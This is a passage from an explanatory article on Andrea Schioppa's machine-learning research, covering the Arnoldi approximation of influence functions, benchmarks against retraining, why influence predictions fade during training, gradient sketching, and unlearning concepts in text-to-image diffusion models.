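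The first defence is that real gradients aren't spread evenly across directions like (1, 1, 1). Schioppa and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ghorbani and others, which observed that training steps tend to line up with the most curved directions. If both gradients are (1, 0.1, 0.01), the full sum is 0.111 and the top two terms give 0.11, so dropping the third loses almost nothing. But the alignment has to be strong. If the squared gradient in each direction is merely proportional to the curvature, every direction contributes equally to self-influence, and keeping ten directions out of 300 million loses nearly all of it.

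They also give two mathematical arguments. One starts from the quadratic function whose lowest point gives the parameter shift in the influence formula. An error of size ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises this function by only ε²λ/2, so errors in flat directions raise it very little. This holds for errors of a given size, but dropping a direction altogether can be a large error. In the example with (1, 1, 1), ignoring the scaling by dataset size, the omitted shift is 1/0.1 = 10, which raises the function by 10² × 0.1/2 = 5. Dropping the most curved direction instead would raise it by 0.05. The function also describes the training loss, while influence is about the loss on a test example, which may be steep in a direction where the training loss is flat.

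The argument from noise is more convincing. The method estimates the Hessian from batches of data, so every eigenvalue has some error. An error of 0.05 changes the inverse of an eigenvalue of 10 by half a percent, but it can double the inverse of an eigenvalue of 0.1. Schioppa and colleagues prove that, for small errors that favour no direction, the variance of the result grows like 1/λ² as the eigenvalue λ shrinks. Dropping the flat directions therefore introduces a systematic error but removes the noisiest terms.

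This would explain how Arnoldi beat the exact Hessian on the small digit network, and the paper attributes the exact method's lower score to eigenvalues close to zero. On the larger digit network, the team also ran Arnoldi on the inverse Hessian to find the smallest eigenvalues instead of the largest. This requires running LiSSA inside every step, which made it about 50 times slower. With ten directions, average precision rose from 84.0 to 91.9, so the flat directions contained useful information, but with 100 directions there was no gain.

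None of these experiments shows that the scores predict the effect of removing an example. A method can find wrong labels just by ranking unusual examples near the top, even if it gets the size of every influence wrong.

### Arnoldi as a baseline

Later benchmarks did test against retraining. In *dattri*, a software library for data attribution, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) compared Arnoldi with other methods on three tasks: retraining after deleting single examples, retraining on random subsets of the data, and finding wrong labels. On neural networks, Arnoldi was close to random in both retraining tests but better than random at finding wrong labels. The exact Hessian was close to random even at finding wrong labels, which agrees with the 2021 result on the small digit network.

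For linear models, Deng and colleagues rated the exact method and LiSSA much better than random in both retraining tests, but Arnoldi only better than random. This is good evidence for the objection, because the full influence formula works well in this setting and dropping directions makes it worse. The choice of approximation explains less on neural networks, where every method was close to random at predicting the effect of deleting one example.

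Bao, Zhang and colleagues got a worse result for Arnoldi in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025). They trained a small language model, with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analysed, and ranked 500 training examples for each of ten test examples. They then measured how closely each method's ranking correlated with that of conjugate gradient, a slow iterative way of computing the inverse Hessian product. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

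| Method | Correlation | Preparation | Time per test example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradient product, no curvature | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Arnoldi | 0.071 | 3.4 hours | 235 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.013 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

EK-FAC, the most accurate method here, ignores interactions between layers. It approximates each layer's block of the Hessian by combining two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries, but EK-FAC stores only about three million numbers. It keeps the flat directions that Arnoldi drops.

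Bao and colleagues compared each method with conjugate gradient rather than with retrained models, which weakens the comparison. A low correlation therefore shows that a method departs from the influence formula, but the method may still predict retraining well. TRAK, which combines several models trained on different subsets of the data, came last in this comparison but did best on neural networks when Deng and colleagues retrained on subsets. Arnoldi did poorly by both standards.

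By 2026, researchers mostly seem to have moved on to other methods. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a data attribution library, mentions Arnoldi only as one of the variants available in dattri. *dattri-LLM* (2026) times curvature methods on a 410-million-parameter language model and names only EK-FAC and its simpler predecessor, K-FAC. In November 2026, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* used EK-FAC to compute influence functions, alongside TRAK, TracIn and SOURCE, which draws on checkpoints from several stages of training.

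## Testing what influence functions measure

By 2023, several groups had found that influence estimates for neural networks poorly predicted the results of actual retraining. In the 2023 paper, Schioppa and colleagues examined the assumptions behind the formula to find out why, then tested whether the formula is useful anyway.

Three of the four authors worked at Google. The fourth, Ivan Titov, researches natural language processing at the universities of Edinburgh and Amsterdam, and Google DeepMind's page for the paper marks Titov as an external author.

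### The assumptions behind the formula

Schioppa, Filippova, Titov and Zablotskaia examine five assumptions about convexity, numerical stability, the training trajectory and parameter divergence. They conclude that most of the problems with these assumptions can be fixed, but parameter divergence cannot.

A network's loss is generally not convex, although the usual derivation assumes it is. Where the loss curves downwards, the equation Hδ + ε∇ℓ(z) = 0 may still have a solution, but training would move away from it. One can instead ask where the same training procedure would end up if z had slightly more weight, and that question has an answer for a loss of any shape. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024), Wei, Padhi and colleagues list the 2023 paper among those whose derivations need neither a convex loss nor a fully trained model.

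Damping is the common remedy for the instability caused by eigenvalues close to zero. It adds a small constant to every eigenvalue instead of dropping the small ones as Arnoldi does. If the measured curvature is 0.001 and the true value is 0.002, adding 0.01 to both reduces the error in the inverse from a factor of two to 9%.

The formula also uses only the final parameters, although an example may have affected the model at many points during training. To include the trajectory, one can differentiate the training steps themselves. Let η be the step size, and let sₜ be the gap between the reweighted run and the original run at step t, per unit of extra weight ε. Then

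sₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)sₜ − η∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

The first term carries the existing gap forward, and the Hessian at that step determines whether the gap shrinks or grows. The second term adds the new contribution from z.

### Why the prediction fades

With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the old gap by 0.9 in a direction with curvature 1. If z contributes a gradient g at every step, the gap settles at −g, which is the value the influence function gives. In a direction with curvature −1, each step multiplies the gap by 1.1, so after 100 steps an early gap has grown by a factor of almost 14,000.

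The equation for sₜ is a tangent-line approximation, so it holds only while the two runs stay close together. Once they are far apart, their gradients and curvature differ, and the slope measured at the start no longer describes either run.

The loss θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 shows this. It has a peak at 0 and lowest points at −1 and 1. Suppose a slight change in one example's weight has put one run at 0.01 and the other at −0.01, and both then move continuously downhill.

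| Time | Gap predicted from the curvature at 0 | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| 5 | 2.97 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 441 | 2.00 |

The prediction is excellent at first but useless by the end of training, even though nothing in the example is random. The paper's central result is that influence functions lose predictive power as training goes on, even when training is deterministic. Fixing the random seed therefore does not solve the problem, and neither does computing the inverse Hessian more accurately.

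Schioppa and colleagues illustrated the result with two models. They trained BERT, a Google language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset), and a ResNet, a standard image network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They tested 32 training examples. To simulate removing one, they subtracted a small multiple of its loss in every batch, so it did not matter which batch the example would have been in. They then compared the predicted and actual changes in loss as training continued. In both models, the predictions gradually stopped being useful.

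Thirty-two examples is a small sample, but Wei and colleagues later repeated the design with 50 examples on the same two datasets and averaged over 100 random orderings of the data. They compared the predictions with the effect of further training, starting from the finished model. On most datasets, scores that simply multiply gradients together agreed well with the actual changes at first and then got worse. Influence functions held steady or even improved with more training, but never agreed as well as the simpler scores did at their best. Accounting for curvature therefore seems to make predictions hold up for longer but lowers their peak accuracy. Agreement was much lower for BERT and the image network than on small tables of data, with every method.

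### Correcting mistakes in a few steps

If the slope is accurate near the current parameters, it should be useful for small changes to them. A training step of size η on an example z changes the loss at z′ by about −η∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ∇ℓ(z). Training on an example with a large gradient product can therefore shift the prediction at z′ quickly, before the approximation becomes inaccurate.

Schioppa and colleagues used this to correct wrong predictions. For each mistake, they picked influential training examples and fine-tuned the model on them for a few steps, which worked in both language and image tasks. To check that a correction didn't change other predictions, they used a measure of retention from a 2021 paper Titov co-wrote on editing facts stored in language models. This is the clearest link between the 2023 paper and Titov's own research.

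The advantage over the baseline was modest where the paper quantifies it. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 2% higher and the corrections took 6% fewer steps. Much of the success may therefore come from fine-tuning on any suitable examples, and less from choosing them by influence.

A successful repair also doesn't identify the cause of the mistake. Suppose a model calls a sarcastic review positive. A few training steps on other sarcastic reviews with the right label may fix the prediction, even if the original error came from something other than wrong labels, such as too few sarcastic reviews in the training set. The repair is enough for someone who only wants a working model, but it doesn't show whether the error would have occurred without a particular source of data.

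### Is retraining the right standard?

A year earlier, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had argued that influence functions are accurate answers to a question other than retraining. They split the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because influence functions describe changes near the trained model, while retraining starts from scratch.
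- The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the parameters close to their current values.
- The non-convergence gap arises because training usually stops early, so further training would change the model even if no example were missing.
- Linearisation error comes from replacing a curve with its tangent.
- Solver error comes from computing the inverse Hessian product only approximately.

Across their tasks, the first three accounted for most of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues regard these as differences in the question, not errors, and defined a new target that leaves them out. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Write θˢ for the parameters where training stopped and c for the damping constant. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

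average D(θ, θˢ) − ε ℓ(z, θ) + (c/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data, the second raises the loss on z, and the third penalises changes in the parameters. With squared error, D is half the squared change in a prediction.

In the earlier example of the mean, the numbers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, but now training stops at 3, before reaching the mean of 4. Continuing without the 10 would move the parameter to 2.5, a shift of −0.5, which combines +1 from finishing the training with −1.5 from deleting the 10. Without damping, the PBRF minimises ½(θ − 3)² − (1/10)(θ − 10)², which gives 1.25, a shift of −1.75. The influence estimate is −1.4, much closer to the PBRF than to the −0.5 from retraining. It also reflects the effect of the 10 better than retraining does, because most of the difference between −1.75 and −0.5 is the +1 from finishing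 the training.

To test the idea, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three versions of the truth. These are the correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
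| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations over 20 examples are noisy, but the noise is too small to explain the difference between the last column and the others. However, the PBRF is close to influence functions by design, an objection that Wei and colleagues also raise. The penalty on moving away from θˢ suppresses the drift that Schioppa and colleagues identified as the limit on prediction. The two papers are therefore compatible. Both groups find that influence functions fail to predict full retraining. Bae and colleagues change the target, while Schioppa and colleagues keep the training process and limit how far ahead one can predict.

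Whether the PBRF or retraining is the right standard depends on the use. Bae and colleagues showed that the PBRF can find mislabelled examples, but a company that wants to know how its model would behave without a disputed set of documents needs the result of retraining without them. A LessWrong post, *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, suggests that the main practical use of influence functions is forming hypotheses about how a change to the dataset would alter behaviour, which would then need testing.

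Researchers have mostly adopted Bae and colleagues' interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to large language models. In October 2026, *Steering by Influence* described the damped formula as exact for the PBRF. A month later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presented the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance.

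Another answer treats training as random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) study how the distribution of possible trained models depends on the data. They found that influence functions emerge as a limit of differentiating through the training steps, without assuming convexity. On this view, the formula may be informative about the average over many runs even when it fails for a single run. The results of Wei and colleagues fit this view, since agreement rose as they averaged over more random orderings. The 2023 result concerns individual pairs of runs, so it doesn't contradict this view.

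Others try to avoid the Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) replaces the inverse Hessian, which does not exist when some eigenvalues are zero, with averages over many plausible parameter settings. In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues looked for the training data behind unintended behaviours and found that simple approximations without curvature matched or beat standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times as fast. None of this work makes it possible to predict what a single retraining run would do, which was the original aim of influence functions.

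### Shrinking gradients without losing them

Gradient products are the part of the method that works over short stretches of training, but the gradients take up a lot of storage. One gradient for GPT-2, a language model with about 124 million parameters, takes around half a gigabyte. Schioppa's solo paper *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) proposed faster ways to compress gradients. It lists Schioppa's affiliation as Google DeepMind in Amsterdam.

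A sketch replaces a long vector with a short random summary that roughly preserves lengths and inner products. The simplest method is to multiply the gradient by a table of random numbers, but the table has D × N entries for a sketch of length D and a model with N parameters. Researchers often saved memory by using the gradient of a single layer instead. Schioppa tested this shortcut on 4,096 pairs of examples in GPT-2. Inner products from the best layer had a correlation of 0.90 with those from the full gradient. The correlation was 0.38 for the sixth layer and 0.16 for the layer that represents the input words. One of the new sketches, AFJL, reached 0.98 with 8,192 numbers per gradient, or about 33 kilobytes.

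The new sketches first mix the coordinates, so that no single one holds all the information. Consider the vector (0, 0, 0, 8). Keeping only the first two coordinates gives (0, 0), and the length is lost. A Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts the coordinates in fixed patterns, turns the vector into (4, −4, −4, 4). Keeping the first two coordinates and multiplying by √2 now gives a vector of length 8, the same as the original. Random sign changes and random multipliers make this work, with high probability, for any vector.

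Older sketches also mixed coordinates, but then looked up entries scattered across memory, which is very slow on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Schioppa moved the random shuffling inside the Hadamard transform, which breaks into small blocks, so the computer can shuffle two sets of 1,024 positions instead of about a million. On a TPU, sketching a GPT-2 gradient took 89 milliseconds with AFJL, compared with 8,997 with the older FJL method. On a GPU, the time hardly changed, but peak memory fell from 6.9 to 2.9 gigabytes. Schioppa also proved that two of the new methods, AFFD and QK, preserve lengths with high probability, and that Fastfood, a popular older method, does not for some vectors.

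These tests measure agreement with full gradient products, not with retraining. Schioppa acknowledges that this agreement may not be the definitive measure of long-term performance, but defends it for the "short time range", citing the 2023 paper.

With the sketches, Schioppa could also study the Hessians of larger models. For a version of GPT-2 with 770 million parameters, 1,000 working vectors would take about 3 terabytes, while 1,000 sketches of about a million numbers each take about 4 gigabytes. Earlier studies of small networks had suggested that negative eigenvalues gradually disappear during training, and that a classifier with K classes has K − 1 unusually large eigenvalues, whose directions the gradient follows. Schioppa found exceptions to both patterns when fine-tuning language models. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, negative eigenvalues stayed comparatively large, and on a task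 with three classes there were six unusually large eigenvalues instead of the predicted two.

The gradient also aligned only weakly with the outlier directions, at 27% for RoBERTa, 35% for the large GPT-2 and 8% for BART, a text-generation model. This weakens one defence of the 2021 Arnoldi method that relied on gradients aligning with the most curved directions, but it doesn't directly refute it, because Arnoldi usually keeps more directions than there are outliers.

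Schioppa also measured intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of random directions in which training can reach 90% of full performance. The search needs only one training run, which starts with few directions and doubles the number whenever progress stalls. Classifying pairs of sentences with RoBERTa took about 8,000 directions. Summarising news articles with BART took between 17 and 34 million when scored on matching words, and all of the roughly 130 million available when scored on matching word pairs. Earlier work had mostly studied classification and found small values, so the result is a useful counterexample, though it rests on one generative task. Later papers on compressing gradients, such as *GraSS* (2025) and *LoRIF* (2026), cite the sketches paper.

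### Removing Van Gogh without damaging Vermeer

The last paper, *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models* (Schioppa, Hoogeboom and Heek, 2024), is about removing the effect of data rather than estimating it. Its subject is how to remove a concept from an image generator. Ideally the result would match a model trained without the unwanted images, but checking that is impractical at this scale. Practical methods therefore adjust the existing model until it stops producing the concept.

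The usual quality scores may not reveal the side effects. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. After EraseDiff removed Van Gogh's style, the model's FID was 9.0, slightly better than the original 9.21, but EraseDiff had also damaged pictures in the style of Vermeer. Schioppa and colleagues proposed a measure called integrity. They give the original and altered models the same prompt and random seed, then use LPIPS, a distance based on neural network features, to measure how different the two images look. The average over many prompts is 0 if nothing has changed.

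They also proposed two methods. Saddle raises the loss on the unwanted images while penalising changes elsewhere. OVW trains the model to produce something else, here a grey background, for the unwanted prompts, and adds protection for related concepts. Schioppa wrote the code and ran the experiments, and all three authors developed the measure and the methods.

| Method | Van Gogh: FID / integrity / still detected | Cats: FID / integrity / still detected |
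|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 9.0 / 0.21 / under 0.01% | 8.3 / 0.26 / 88% |
| Selective Amnesia | 9.7 / 0.20 / under 0.01% | 20.8 / 0.33 / 0.25% |
| Saddle | 9.4 / 0.09 / 2.5% | 11.3 / 0.13 / 0.64% |
| OVW | 9.0 / 0.08 / under 0.01% | 11.3 / 0.12 / 9.1% |

Both new methods change other images much less, but they don't always remove the target concept better. Cats were harder to remove than Van Gogh, probably because they appear in far more of the training data. The methods have a built-in advantage on integrity because they train on a close proxy for it, but the Vermeer pictures show that the measure detects real damage. The detection rates are less reliable, since EraseDiff scored almost zero on Van Gogh even though traces of the original painting remained visible.

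A search found no publication by Schioppa later than the unlearning paper of November 2024. ML Anthology, a catalogue that covers only some machine-learning venues, also lists nothing from 2025 or 2026.
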